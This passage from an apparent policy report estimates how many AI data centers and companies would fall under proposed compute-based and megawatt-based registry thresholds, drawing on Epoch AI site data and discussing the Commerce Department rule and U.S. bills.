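The 13 include all five Amazon sites with capacity in operation, as well as Huawei's and VNET's sites in China. The most striking is Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana. It had 685,912 H100e in September, more than any site but Colossus 2 and Fairwater Atlanta, spread over 16 buildings with about 43,000 each. Under the Commerce Department's rule, Amazon would have had to report New Carlisle if a chain of fast links joined at least two of its buildings. Amazon would know whether such links exist, but they can't be seen in satellite images. If a registry used clusters, owners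 like Amazon would have to tell the government how their networks are laid out before anyone else could tell whether they were covered.

### Counting physical chips

The database lists chips by type, but at growing sites the total often includes chips planned for later. For those sites, the tally estimates the number of chips now running by dividing the operating capacity by the speed of the chip type. A few sites have no chip type listed for some or all of their capacity, so three rows show a range.

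| Limit (physical chips) | Sites | United States | Sites above the same number of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 69 | 60 | 69 |
| 50,000 | 49 or 50 | 44 or 45 | 61 |
| 100,000 | 32 to 34 | 27 to 29 | 47 |
| 200,000 | 17 to 19 | 16 to 18 | 22 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A limit of 100,000 chips covers about 13 fewer sites than a limit of 100,000 H100e. Most of the difference comes from new sites that use fast chips. Eleven Meta sites have more than 100,000 H100e, but only two of them, Prometheus in Ohio and Hillsboro 2 in Oregon, have more than 100,000 chips. Meta's Jeffersonville, Indiana, site reaches 203,133 H100e with about 80,000 B300s. However, the chip limit adds Alibaba's Zhangbei site and Amazon's site in Berwick, Pennsylvania, which has 123,838 Trainium2 chips but only 81,354 H100e.

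New Carlisle has the most chips, about 1,045,000 Trainium2s, and is the only site with more than a million. Colossus 2, with about 440,000 Nvidia chips, is the largest AI data center in the world by computing capacity and the only site above a million H100e. A 500,000-chip limit would cover New Carlisle and Google's New Albany site but miss every site that runs on Nvidia chips, including Colossus 2.

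If the withdrawn export plan's tiers refer to GB300s, its 100,000-chip tier equals about 252,000 H100e. Fourteen existing sites are above that threshold, though CoreWeave's in Denton, Texas, is almost exactly at it. The plan concerned foreign installations, and only one of the 14, Nusajaya, is outside the United States. No foreign site had reached the 200,000-chip tier by September. All nine foreign sites on the list are far above the lowest tier of 1,000 chips, but so are many smaller installations that the database doesn't cover.

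### The same limits on earlier dates

Each figure in the database has a date, so the count can be repeated for past dates. The last column of the table shows a threshold that starts at 10^20 in FP8 at the end of 2024 and then doubles every seven months. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest site has grown at that rate since August 2024.

| Date | 10^20 in FP8 | 10^20 in FP16 | 10^21 in FP8 | Limit doubling every seven months |
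|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2024 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| June 30, 2025 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| December 31, 2025 | 33 | 23 | 0 | 11 |
| June 30, 2026 | 56 | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| September 4, 2026 | 61 | 46 | 7 | 8 |

In these data, no site exceeded President Biden's limit of 10^20 in FP8 when he signed the order in October 2023. Richmond 1 was the first to pass it, in June 2024. When the Commerce Department published its proposed rule on September 11, 2024, three sites were above the limit in FP8 (Richmond 1, Papillion and Colossus 1) and none in FP16. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s at the time, about 1% too few to exceed it in FP16. Given these counts, the department's forecast that no more than 15 companies would have to report looks reasonable, even allowing for companies that were planning large clusters or training runs.

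The number of sites above the FP8 limit then grew sevenfold in the 18 months to June 2026. It rose by 10 in the first half of 2025, by 15 in the second half and by 23 in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the number of sites covered by a registry with a fixed limit would double about every six and a half months. The counts depend slightly on the dates chosen. Google's site in Mesa, Arizona, opened on July 1, 2025, by the researchers' estimate, so moving the second date in the table one day later would add a nineteenth site.

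The early counts are too low because the database leaves out most data centers that began operating before 2024. The researchers also look for sites that are large now or soon will be, so they are more likely to miss a site that was large in 2024 and has not grown since. Both gaps make growth look faster than it was.

Earlier versions of the data show how much the past can change. The database launched in November 2025 with 13 sites, according to Epoch AI, so a count at that time could not have exceeded 13. The September 2026 data put 29 sites above the FP8 limit in that same month. The June 2026 table gives lower figures than the September data for every date on which the two can be compared:

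| Date | June 2026 table | September 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2024 | 5 | 8 |
| June 30, 2025 | 12 | 18 |
| December 31, 2025 | 21 | 33 |
| June 11, 2026 | 34 | 51 |

The September count is 50% to 60% higher than the June count on each date, though the two versions are only three months apart. Growth is almost the same in both, at 6.8-fold in the June table and 6.4-fold in the September data, so the growth rate is a more reliable finding than the number of sites.

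The count rose from 34 in June to 61 in September, but only 10 sites passed the limit over the summer. The other 17 are the net result of changes to the database. Epoch AI added 17 sites that were already above the limit on June 11, split Lake Mariner in two, and raised its estimate for Google's Red Oak site in Texas from 47,000 to 108,135 H100e. It also cut its estimate for Zhangbei and moved the opening of the large Pryor building to a later date, which removed two sites from the count. The newly added sites include four of the six foreign ones and all three Richmond entries.

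In the June data, 31 American sites were above the FP8 limit, 25 sites in total were above the FP16 limit (23 of them American), and four sites were above 10^21 in FP8. All these figures have since risen, and the American share has stayed near 90%.

### A fixed limit or a rising one

With a fixed limit, a registry becomes longer and less selective every month. The typical site above 10^20 in FP8 had about 1.8 times the required capacity at the end of 2024 and 3.4 times by September 2026. Officials would have a fairly complete list of sites that could do a 10^26-operation training run, but the list would include both Colossus 2 and sites a twentieth of its size. Owners would at least have a stable rule, since a listed site would stay listed unless its owner removed chips, and a company planning a building could tell years ahead whether it would have to register.

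Raising the limit too slowly would not keep the registry short. If the law had doubled the 10^20 limit in FP8 on January 1, 2026, the new limit would have been 101,061 H100e, the same as the table's 10^20 limit in FP16. The registry would have shrunk from 33 sites to 23 that day, then grown to 46 by September. Keeping it at 33 sites would have required more than tripling the original limit by September, to about 165,000 H100e, and keeping it at the eight sites of December 2024 would have required at least 332,000.

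Raising the limit once a year would also make some sites leave the registry and soon return. Ten sites would have left on January 1, 2026, and five of them would have been back by September. One of the five, Meta's Prometheus, had 91,966 H100e at the end of 2025 and would have been dropped, but it reached 410,270 on January 18, when five more buildings went into operation. The registry would have omitted one of the world's largest AI projects while it was growing fastest. A registry could avoid this by keeping a site on the list for a year or two after it falls below the limit, or by counting capacity due to open within six months, as the Commerce Department's rule did for new clusters.

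A limit that doubles every seven months, in step with the largest sites, keeps the registry at eight to twelve sites throughout the period. In September 2026 the limit would be about 370,000 H100e. This registry would be cheap to run, but it would include only the largest sites and leave out 53 others that are above the original limit and hold about 60% of the listed capacity. Growth at Colossus 2 doesn't make those sites any less able to train a dangerous model. A formula based on the largest site is also hard to apply, because owners can't know next year's limit without knowing what competitors will build, and someone has to estimate the size of the largest site before the law can take effect.

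If the registry is meant to cover everyone who could train a model as capable as those of 2023, the limit should fall as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit equal to 10^20 in October 2023 would now be about 1,900 H100e, or roughly 750 B300s. All 69 sites are above that, most by a factor of more than 50. An unknown number of university clusters, small cloud companies and corporate server rooms are also above it, and public data are far from a complete count of them.

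## Counting sites above megawatt thresholds

On September 4, 2026, at least 46 AI sites had more than 100 MW of IT power, 42 of them in the United States. Ten had more than 300 MW, and none had reached 1,000 MW. If the limit refers to facility power, the counts rise to between 50 and 56 sites at 100 MW, between 12 and 21 at 300 MW, and two at 1,000 MW. For limits below 100 MW, the count is only a minimum. A limit that applied to all data centers, whatever their use, would also catch many sites that run no AI, but public evidence allows only a rough estimate of how many.

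### IT power against facility power

The megawatt count covers the same 69 operating sites as the count by computing capacity and uses the same dated entries. Globaia's copy of the database lists sites by eventual computing capacity, smallest first, so a site's position in the list doesn't show its current size. For example, Anthropic's site at Lake Mariner, New York, has 42 MW today but comes well after Colossus 1, which has 340 MW.

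The file gives IT power but not facility power, so the table estimates facility power by multiplying each site's IT power by 1.2 and by 1.4, Epoch AI's two default ratios. Each cell shows the total number of sites, with the American and foreign counts in brackets.

| Limit (MW) | IT power | Facility power, at 1.2 times IT | Facility power, at 1.4 times IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68 (59 + 9) | 69 (60 + 9) | 69 (60 + 9) |
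| 50 | 60 (54 + 6) | 64 (57 + 7) | 65 (57 + 8) |
| 100 | 46 (42 + 4) | 50 (45 + 5) | 56 (50 + 6) |
| 300 | 10 (10 + 0) | 12 (12 + 0) | 21 (18 + 3) |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2 (2 + 0) | 2 (2 + 0) |

The definition of power matters most at 300 MW, where it can double the count. Eleven sites have between 221 and 284 MW of IT power. Two of them, CoreWeave's in Denton, Texas, and Amazon's in Madison County, Mississippi, exceed 300 MW of facility power whether it is 1.2 or 1.4 times IT power. The other nine exceed it only at 1.4. Four of the nine are Google sites with three buildings each and 237 or 238 MW of IT power, or about 285 MW of facility power at 1.2, the default for Google. Using 1.2 for Google and Amazon and 1.4 for the other sites in this range gives 16 sites above 300 MW, 13 of them American. The same method gives 52 to 54 sites above 100 MW, depending on the ratio used for Meta and Microsoft.

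Companies don't always specify which kind of power their figures refer to. In a stock market filing, the owner of Colossus 2 said its first cluster there had about 210 MW of "compute power". The researchers took this to mean the power of the servers alone, which implies 239 MW of IT power and, if facility power is 1.4 times IT power, about 335 MW of facility power. A 300 MW limit would have covered the cluster only if it applied to facility power. Anthropic said it would use more than 300 MW at Colossus 1, which the researchers presumed was IT power.

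Some sites are so close to a limit that its exact wording decides whether they count. The cloud company Nebius has a site in Vineland, New Jersey, with an estimated 50 MW of IT power. PJM's reporting plan sets its limit at "50 MW or more", which would include the site if the limit refers to IT power, but the Barragán–Beyer bill's "more than 50 MW" would not. The count at 100 MW of IT power is less sensitive to wording, because no site has between 88 and 103 MW. Google's site in Columbus, Ohio, is only 1% above 300 MW.

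The opening dates add more uncertainty than the rounding does. Seven sites passed 100 MW of IT power between June 30 and September 4, and all seven dates are estimates based on earlier images, schedules or typical construction times. If none of the buildings that took these sites past 100 MW had opened by September 4, the count would be 39 instead of 46.

The largest sites have grown since. In late November, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 and New Carlisle each had more than 1,000 MW of IT power. Stargate Abilene was still below that, but its eight buildings would need about 1,180 MW of facility power in total, using the researchers' figure of 147 MW each, so a 1,000 MW threshold based on facility power would probably catch all three.

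### The xAI site in Atlanta and the 20 MW limit

The smallest site in the file is a cluster that xAI, now SpaceXAI, has in an Atlanta data center run by QTS. According to the notes in Globaia's copy, it has 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 older A100s. These numbers come from documents submitted to a Fulton County development agency and reported by Business Insider in February 2025. The cluster has an estimated 17.3 MW of IT power.

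A 20 MW limit on IT power would miss this site, which has about 17 MW. A 20 MW limit on facility power would probably catch it, because its facility power is about 24 MW if the ratio of facility to IT power is 1.4, and 20.8 MW if the ratio is 1.2. The two limits would give the same result only if overhead were below 15%, which is less than either default ratio assumes. This site accounts for the difference between 68 and 69 in the table.

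The estimate is also uncertain because QTS rents the building to several tenants, so the researchers could not attribute the cooling equipment in satellite images to xAI alone. They instead estimated the cluster's power from the number of chips, assuming about 1.4 kW of IT power for each. If the true figure were 1.6 kW, the cluster would need just under 20 MW, and a slightly higher figure would put it over the limit even before counting cooling.

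Sharing the building also raises the legal question of whose load counts. The U.S. Senate's moratorium bill, S. 4214, combines the buildings and equipment that one entity owns or operates, "regardless of whether the site is a single-occupant or multi-occupant facility". If that entity is xAI, which owns the racks, the load is 17.3 MW plus perhaps a share of the cooling. If it is QTS, which operates the building, the load includes every other tenant's computers. Another 2.7 MW from those tenants would take the building over 20 MW in IT power alone. QTS would then be responsible for an AI data center in which it may own no AI chips.

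The cluster has more than 12,000 chips, so it would probably also meet the bill's "at scale" test, and the bill would then cover it regardless of its power.

The Warner bill's 25 MW threshold would miss the Atlanta cluster if it counted only xAI's share of the building, unless overhead exceeded 44%. CoreWeave's site in Dalton, Georgia, is the doubtful case at that threshold. It has 28 MW of IT power, or about 39 MW of facility power at a facility-to-IT ratio of 1.4. If it ran at the 60–80% of capacity that Epoch AI considers typical, its average consumption would be about 24 to 31 MW. Whether Dalton has to file could therefore depend on whether "power demand" means the peak or the average.

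The Atlanta case changes the tally by one because it is the only site in the file with between 14 and 20 MW of IT power. A complete list would include an unknown number of sites in that range, and it would be similarly unclear whether to count most of them, so they would affect the tally more.

### How the megawatt counts have grown

The next table repeats the IT power count for earlier dates.

| Date | Above 20 MW | Above 50 MW | Above 100 MW | Above 300 MW |
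|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2024 | 19 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| June 30, 2025 | 25 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| December 31, 2025 | 40 | 35 | 23 | 4 |
| June 30, 2026 | 63 | 56 | 39 | 9 |
| September 4, 2026 | 68 | 60 | 46 | 10 |

The number of sites above 100 MW rose more than sixfold in the 18 months to June 2026, nearly as fast as the number above 10^20 FP8 operations per second. The early figures are probably too low, as in the computing count.

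By September, a threshold of 100 MW of IT power and a threshold of 10^20 FP16 operations per second each caught 46 sites, 43 of which were the same. Only the megawatt threshold caught Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska; Amazon's in Berwick, Pennsylvania; and Alibaba's in Zhangbei, China, which have older or slower chips. Only the computing threshold caught Google's sites in Arcola, Virginia; Red Oak, Texas; and Waltham Cross, England, which use newer TPUs and have between 77 and 88 MW.

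The match between the two counts is temporary. In December 2024, six sites were above 100 MW and only one was above the FP16 limit, because most chips then did less computing per megawatt. The next generation of chips will reverse the gap, with more sites above the computing limit than above 100 MW. Microsoft is due to use a site in Narvik, Norway, with 30,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and the researchers expect the site to open at the end of 2026. It would have 265,000 H100e, more than five times the FP8 limit, on 92 MW of IT power. At the ratios forecast for Rubin sites, a site could reach the FP8 limit of 10^20 operations per second with 17 to 20 MW. An AI site could then be above the computing limit but below a 20 MW threshold, which is not true of any current site in the file.

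A megawatt forecast based on this file should use the notes as well as the power column, which appears too low for some future dates. The December 31, 2026, entry for CoreWeave's site in Ellendale, North Dakota, describes 250 MW in operation but lists only 88 MW of IT power. B200 chips could not deliver the entry's 300,000 H100e on 88 MW. Amazon's site in Madison County, Mississippi, stays at 284 MW in March 2027 even though two more buildings open and its computing capacity rises by 40%. If the new buildings resemble the first five, the site will have nearly 400 MW. A forecast based only on the power column would put Ellendale below a 100 MW threshold and Madison County below a 300 MW one, probably wrongly in both cases.

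### Which of these counts can be trusted

As in the count by computing capacity, the list undercounts small sites because Epoch AI's search often misses them. Of the 60 American sites in operation, 42 have more than 100 MW of IT power, 12 have more than 50 and up to 100 MW, and six have 50 MW or less. Seven of the 18 sites at or below 100 MW are the first phases of projects that the researchers expect to exceed 100 MW. The other 11 have no forecast growth beyond that size.

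The counts at 20 and 50 MW are therefore minimums, probably well below the true totals. Lowering the threshold from 100 to 20 MW adds only 17 American sites, but this small increase reflects gaps in the search more than a scarcity of smaller sites.

At 100 MW the count is much better, because a site of that size needs a large substation, rows of generators and cooling equipment that satellites can see. It still misses some sites. QTS's Richmond 1 campus in Virginia passed 100 MW in February 2025 and reached 238 MW that November, but Epoch AI's public data did not include it in June 2026. DayOne's site in Kempas, Malaysia, was missing from Epoch AI's list in September and appeared by late November, although DayOne had already counted it in the 390 MW that it reported as in service around the city of Johor in January.

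American sites of 300 MW or more are less likely to be missing, and the larger problem is how to group buildings. The three QTS campuses in Sandston, Virginia, have 238, 180 and 144 MW. Counted as one site, they would have 562 MW and be the eleventh site above 300 MW. The two entries at Lake Mariner have 58 and 42 MW. Combined, they would have exactly 100 MW and be covered by a threshold of "100 MW or more" but not by one of "more than 100 MW".

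For China, none of the megawatt counts is reliable. The file has only three Chinese sites in operation, all above 150 MW.

### Data centers that do no AI work

The Warner bill, the EIA's survey and California's AB 1577 would apply to data centers of every kind. Even at the AI sites in the file, the AI chips' power can be much less than the whole campus's. The file lists Amazon's site in New Albany, Ohio, at 213 MW, which according to the notes is only the roughly 44% of the campus's IT power that the researchers believe serves leading AI chips. The full figure would be about 480 MW. With a 300 MW threshold, New Albany would be included in a registry of all data centers but not in a registry of AI capacity.

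Bitcoin mines could be an even larger source of difference. In September 2025, TeraWulf had 245 MW of Bitcoin mining capacity running at Lake Mariner and 22.5 MW for AI and similar work. The AI tally lists the site at 16 MW of IT power that October. A 100 MW limit based on power alone would have covered the site if the law treated a mine as a data center, but its AI section was too small to meet even a 20 MW limit on IT power. Several of CoreWeave's sites also began as mines, including those in Denton and Afton, Texas. Under a limit based on power alone, such a site might have had to register years before its first AI chip arrived, and the chip's arrival would not have changed the registration.

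No public source appears to sort all American data centers by megawatts, so an estimate has to start from the EIA's forecast of 1,400 filings at its 1 MW limit. That forecast is also a rough ceiling for any higher limit, so the number of American data centers above 20 MW should be between the 59 AI sites in the tally and 1,400.

The range narrows if we assume that each doubling of the threshold removes the same fraction of the remaining sites. If 1,400 sites exceed 1 MW and only the 42 AI sites exceed 100 MW, each doubling removes about 41%. But 42 is too low for the total, because some data centers above 100 MW do little or no AI work. If the total were 84, each doubling would remove about 35%. The table shows the results for both assumptions.

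| Limit (MW of IT power) | AI sites in the tally, US | All US data centers, if 42 exceed 100 MW | All US data centers, if 84 exceed 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59 | 140 | 225 |
| 25 | 59 | 120 | 195 |
| 50 | 54 | 70 | 130 |

These estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude. The EIA figure is a forecast of filings, and some owners may not file, especially if the survey is voluntary. The number of general cloud campuses above 100 MW is a guess, and the AI boom may have produced more very large sites than a smooth curve predicts. Still, the estimates suggest that the Warner bill would catch at least a hundred American sites, about twice the number implied by a list of known AI sites, and quite possibly several hundred.

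A common shortcut is to assume that the number of sites halves with every doubling of the limit. Applied to the EIA's 1,400 expected filings, it gives 28 sites at 50 MW. The tally already includes 54 American AI sites above that size, before adding any ordinary data centers, so either large sites are more common than the shortcut implies or the EIA expects too few filings.

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report their energy and water use each year, and the first reports were due in September 2024. In Britain, the cyber security bill that the government introduced in November 2025 set its threshold at 1 MW of IT power, or 10 MW for a data center that serves only its owner's business. Both measures specify IT power, which avoids the ambiguity in the American moratorium bill.

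Neither rule helps much in counting AI sites. The EU publishes combined figures for countries and for the whole Union, so an outsider can't pick out the sites above 20 or 100 MW. The September file contains one operating site in the EU, the 33 MW first phase of a campus at Sines, Portugal, and one in Britain, Google's 88 MW building at Waltham Cross. Both are far above the European thresholds. A full register at 500 kW or 1 MW would consist almost entirely of sites that no AI database lists.

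Britain's higher threshold for companies' own data centers is a useful idea for reducing irrelevant filings in a registry. It would exempt a 5 MW hall that a bank uses for its own records, but not a 5 MW building that rents space to others. But an AI developer with its own building would also get the higher threshold, even though its chips might be what officials want to know about.

### How far rack density and liquid cooling narrow the list

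The 59 American sites above 20 MW of IT power can show whether the equipment conditions in the U.S. Senate's moratorium bill (liquid cooling or 20 kW per rack) would exclude any known AI site.

Thirty-two of the 59 sites have at least some Nvidia B200s or B300s. At the power per chip that the database implies for B200s, a rack of 72 draws about 130 kW, more than six times the limit. Ordinary eight-chip servers draw about 15 kW each, so two in a rack also exceed the limit. Three sites have only H100s, according to the file, and they exceed the limit if their racks hold two servers.

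The remaining 24 are harder to check from outside. Seventeen are listed under Google or use Google's chips, four are Amazon sites that use only Trainium chips, and the three QTS campuses near Richmond have no chips listed. The database's figures imply that a rack would need about 27 Trainium2 chips to reach 20 kW. Satellite images can show a cooling tower, but not whether liquid reaches the chips or stops at the air conditioning, or how many chips are in a rack.

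All 59 known AI sites run tens of megawatts of AI hardware, so the "at scale" clause would probably cover any that failed the equipment test. The rack and cooling conditions therefore make a real difference only to data centers whose AI use is small or unknown.

The conditions may exclude fewer of those sites than they seem to. The bill requires a site to be able to deliver 20 kW to "a single server rack", and read literally, one such rack is enough. A 30 MW building full of ordinary servers could qualify because its operator had fitted out one dense row for a customer. If regulators instead required most of the racks to be that dense, many ordinary data centers would not qualify. The rough model above puts the number of American sites that meet the 20 MW part of the definition between 59 and about 225, and the interpretation of "a single server rack" could move the final figure across most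 of that range. Only the owners know how much power their racks can take, so the Energy Department would have to ask them before publishing the reports the bill requires.

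## Counting the owners and operators who would register

On September 4, 2026, 61 sites exceeded 10^20 operations per second in FP8, and at least 11 companies owned the chips at those sites. Measured in FP16, 46 sites exceeded that threshold, with chips owned by at least eight companies. At 10^21 in FP8, there were seven sites, with chips owned by six companies. The count also depends on who has to register. At the 10^20 FP8 threshold, at least 16 companies would register if the rule applied to those that run the buildings, and at least eight if it applied to those that do the computing.

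| Limit (operations per second) | Sites | Chip owners | Building operators | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 in FP8 | 61 | 11 | 16 | 8 |
| 10^20 in FP16 | 46 | 8 | 11 | 7 |
| 10^21 in FP8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The company counts are all minimums, tallied from Globaia's September copy of the site data and Epoch AI's June list of the largest sites' owners and users. The operator column assumes that a company runs the building its chips are in unless the site's name or notes point to a landlord or developer.

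### A few owners hold most of the sites

The next table gives the number of sites above 10^20 in FP8 for each chip owner, in the June and September data.

| Chip owner | June 11 | September 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 12 | 17 |
| Meta | 4 | 14 |
| CoreWeave | 2 | 6 |
| Microsoft | 5 | 5 |
| Amazon | 3 | 5 |
| SpaceXAI | 2 | 2 |
| Oracle | 2 | 2 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 0 |
| Fluidstack | 1 | 0 |
| Huawei, Nebius, Core42, AI XPV Platform | 0 | 1 each |
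| Owner not counted | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 34 | 61 |

Google and Meta together had 31 of the 61 sites in September. Google's lead is smaller by capacity. In June it had 35% of the qualifying sites but only about 22% of their combined H100e, because many of its sites were near the bottom of the range.

The last group is sites run by companies that rent out buildings, where the tally lists no owner for the chips. In September these were QTS's three Richmond campuses; STACK's site in Manassas, Virginia; DayOne's in Malaysia; and VNET's in China. If each of these six sites had a different tenant, and none of those tenants was already in the table, the number of owners would be 17 instead of 11.

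The choice between the FP8 and FP16 readings can change how many companies would have to register. In the June data, moving from FP8 to FP16 cut the number of sites by a quarter, from 34 to 25, but left the same nine named owners. In the September data, it again cut the number of sites by a quarter, from 61 to 46, but also reduced the number of owners from 11 to eight. The three that drop out, Nebius, Core42 and AI XPV Platform, each have a single site of between 56,000 and 72,000 H100e.

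Huawei may not belong on the FP16 list either. The September data put its Horinger site at 117,231 H100e, but that figure includes a building that researchers assumed had opened in July. Epoch AI's page puts the site at 81,000, which would take Huawei off the list and leave seven American companies, plus any unnamed tenants.

In the June data, four owners had data centers above a threshold of 10^21 in FP8. They were Amazon, Meta, SpaceXAI and Oracle. Microsoft was due to become the fifth on June 14, when Epoch AI expected the company's Fairwater Atlanta site to double in size. Google was the sixth by September. Oracle counted only because of Stargate Abilene, which was barely above the threshold in September.

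### The Commerce Department's estimate

The Commerce Department's proposed rule, published in the Federal Register in September 2024, gives the only official estimate of how many companies a computing threshold would cover: "between zero and 15 companies". The estimate covers training runs as well as clusters. The range is wide, given that the department had sent a mandatory survey to likely AI developers less than eight months earlier.

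The site data fit the lower part of that range. Of the three sites above the FP8 limit when the notice appeared, one was Google's, one was SpaceXAI's (then xAI's), and the third had an unnamed tenant. Meta's site in Hillsboro, Oregon, and Microsoft's in Goodyear, Arizona, passed the limit within the six-month planning period the rule covered, bringing the number of named owners to four.

The same rule applied in September 2026 would clearly cover seven American chip owners: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, SpaceXAI and Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic own few chips, but they would almost certainly have had to report training runs, bringing the total to nine companies.

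It is unclear whether three more would have to report, because the rule's definition of a "covered U.S. person" includes organizations formed under American law and individuals located in the United States but does not mention foreign companies located there. Core42, a subsidiary of the AI company G42 in the United Arab Emirates, has its chips in New York State. It would have to report if it held them through an American company, but perhaps not if it held them directly. The same question arises for Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam with chips in New Jersey, and for AI XPV Platform, whose chips are also in New York State.

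The six-month clause could add a thirteenth company, Cipher Mining, which Globaia lists as the chip owner at Barber Lake, a Texas site due to open at the end of December for Anthropic's use. That listing may be wrong, because Cipher's press release describes a ten-year hosting agreement with Fluidstack, which suggests that Cipher supplies the building and another company supplies the chips.

The total is therefore between nine and 13, still under the department's ceiling of 15, even though the number of sites has grown from three to 61. It could pass 15 if at least three of the four American sites with unnamed tenants had owners who were not already on the list, or if sites are missing from the data. The department expected the number of companies to grow as the technology spread. On this evidence it has, but far more slowly than the number of sites, because the same few companies have built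 most of the new ones.

Somewhat more companies would file than are above the threshold, because the rule would require a company that had filed once and then had nothing to report to confirm that every quarter for seven quarters. A company that sold its only large cluster would keep filing for almost two more years.

### Operators and users

If operators had to register, the September list would grow from 11 to at least 16, because CoreWeave, Oracle and several smaller chip owners rent space from other companies. For example, CoreWeave rents space from Core Scientific in Denton, Texas, and Marble, North Carolina, from Chirisa in Chester, Virginia, and from Bulk Infrastructure in Norway. These three landlords would register the four sites instead of CoreWeave.

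Operators would be easier to find than owners. The sites with unnamed tenants all have a known operator, such as QTS or DayOne, so an operator registry could list a name for each of those sites. But QTS, like the hypothetical Alder, might not know what chips its tenants have, so the law would have to let operators ask or require tenants to tell them.

A registry of users would have only eight names at the FP8 limit: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's AI lab DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, G42 and Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. If DeepMind counts as part of Google, only four companies would be on both the user list and the owner list. Amazon and Oracle would not be on the user list, although they own the chips at seven of the 61 sites.

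The user list is also the least sensitive to the limit. At 10^21 in FP8, only G42 drops out of the eight names. Leading developers use some of the largest sites, so a high limit still catches them. A government that only wanted to know who was doing the most advanced work could set the limit very high and lose little information, provided that it asked who the users were.

The count of eight users could be too high or too low, because outsiders rarely know who uses a site. Of the 61 sites, 39 are not expected to grow beyond 290,000 H100e. The September data mark the owner's identity as "confident" at 33 of these 39 sites but the user's at only 13, and 11 of those 13 are Meta's own sites. The data name no user at another 13. They list OpenAI as the user of most of CoreWeave's sites, but label this "speculative".

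A company that rents chips can also rent them to others. Nebius owns the chips at the site in Vineland, New Jersey, and Microsoft probably rents them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Microsoft gets computing capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents some of it to its own customers. If one of those customers trained a model in Vineland, a law that required "the user" to register could mean Microsoft or the customer.

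Stargate Abilene shows how the three rules would work at one campus. Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI uses them and Crusoe developed the site. Each rule would produce one filing, from a different company:

- Oracle could report the type and number of chips, and would also file for its site in Indonesia.
- OpenAI could describe the models it trains there, and would also file for other sites where it rents capacity.
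- Crusoe could report the buildings and their power supply, but it has no other site above the limit in the data, so only an operator rule would add it to the registry.

Whether owners or operators must register will matter more as Abilene grows. In June, Epoch AI listed a separate "Crusoe Abilene Expansion", with Microsoft as both owner and user, and projected that it would reach 1.5 million H100e in November 2027. An owner rule would then require separate filings from Oracle and Microsoft, while under an operator rule Crusoe could file once for a campus of about 2.5 million H100e.

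A law could require all three to register. At the FP8 limit, the September list would then have at least 25 companies, including both Core42 and its parent, G42. A regulator could still handle a list that short, and could check one company's answers against another's. But one site could produce three forms with three different capacity figures, and someone would have to reconcile them.

### Lake Mariner and the rule for one site

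The number of owners also depends on how the law defines a site, most clearly at the Lake Mariner campus in New York State. In June, Epoch AI had a single record for the campus, with about 110,000 H100e, that listed Fluidstack as the owner and Anthropic and G42 as users. The two September records list different owners.

| | Core42 record | Anthropic record |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Core42 | AI XPV Platform |
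| Company leasing the buildings | Core42 | Fluidstack |
| Likely user | G42 | Anthropic |
| Chips | Nvidia B200 (estimated) | Google TPU v7 (estimated) |
| Capacity (H100e) | 72,000 | 59,000 |
| IT power (MW) | 58 | 42 |

The figures come from Epoch AI's *Core42 Lake Mariner* and *Anthropic Lake Mariner*. Fluidstack, the owner in June, now leases the Anthropic buildings. A registry that relied on the June record would have written to the wrong company.

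Splitting the campus into two records explains most of the September drop in owners between the FP8 and FP16 readings. Each half exceeds only the FP8 limit, so both chip owners count under FP8 and neither counts under FP16. If the campus were one record with Fluidstack as its owner, the counts would be 10 in FP8 and nine in FP16 instead of 11 and eight. If the law treated the campus as one site but required every chip owner there to file, the counts would be 11 and 10.

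Core42 is on the FP8 list only if its second building is counted. Epoch AI counts that building as operational from March 31, 2026, but a drone video from May 8 showed none of its cooling fans moving. If the building was still idle, Core42 had about 20,000 H100e in use and would not have had to register under a limit that counted only running chips. Epoch AI concluded from July satellite images that both buildings were operating.

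The Anthropic buildings should be far above every version of the 10^20 limit by early 2027, when Epoch AI projects 527,000 H100e. That would put AI XPV Platform on the 10^21 list if performance is counted in FP8, however a site is defined. In July, Epoch AI expected the whole campus to reach 1,046,000 H100e with 436 MW. The two newer records add up to the same power but only about 599,000 H100e, so the assumed chips must have changed.

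Lake Mariner seems to be one site under Epoch AI's definition, which uses a 10 km rule of thumb. The Senate moratorium bill, S. 4214, sets no distance and instead groups buildings and equipment by who owns or operates them. If TeraWulf, which developed the campus, counts as the operator, the whole campus is one data center under the bill. If officials go by who owns the chips, the campus is two data centers, both above 20 MW.

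The two definitions can also give different counts for sites that are far apart. Google's campuses in Papillion, Nebraska, and Council Bluffs, Iowa, are about 30 km apart, so Epoch AI lists them separately. The bill combines connected sites, so these could count as one if "connected" included a fast data link. Each campus has 237 MW, so Google would be covered either way, and the choice of definition would affect the number of registry entries but not the number of companies.

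Neither definition combines sites based on distance alone. Meta's site in Sarpy County, Nebraska, is less than 3 km from Google's Papillion campus, but the two count separately because they share neither an owner nor an operator. This test can't be applied when the owner is undisclosed. Microsoft's SAT40 site in San Antonio has 64,679 H100e, and Vantage runs a site about 1.4 km away with 38,706 H100e and an undisclosed chip owner. If that owner were Microsoft, the two would be one site of 103,385 H100e under Epoch AI's definition, just above the FP16 limit. The registry would gain a site but no company, because Microsoft would be on it anyway.

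### A limit for the whole company

A law could avoid defining a site by counting all the chips a company owns. This would add owners whose medium-sized sites exceed the limit only when combined. Alibaba has 31,885 H100e at its Zhangbei site and very probably more than 19,000 elsewhere, which would put it over the limit of 50,531. Firmus has 46,488 H100e at its Melbourne site and is also building in Tasmania. About 1,600 more B300s would put it over the limit.

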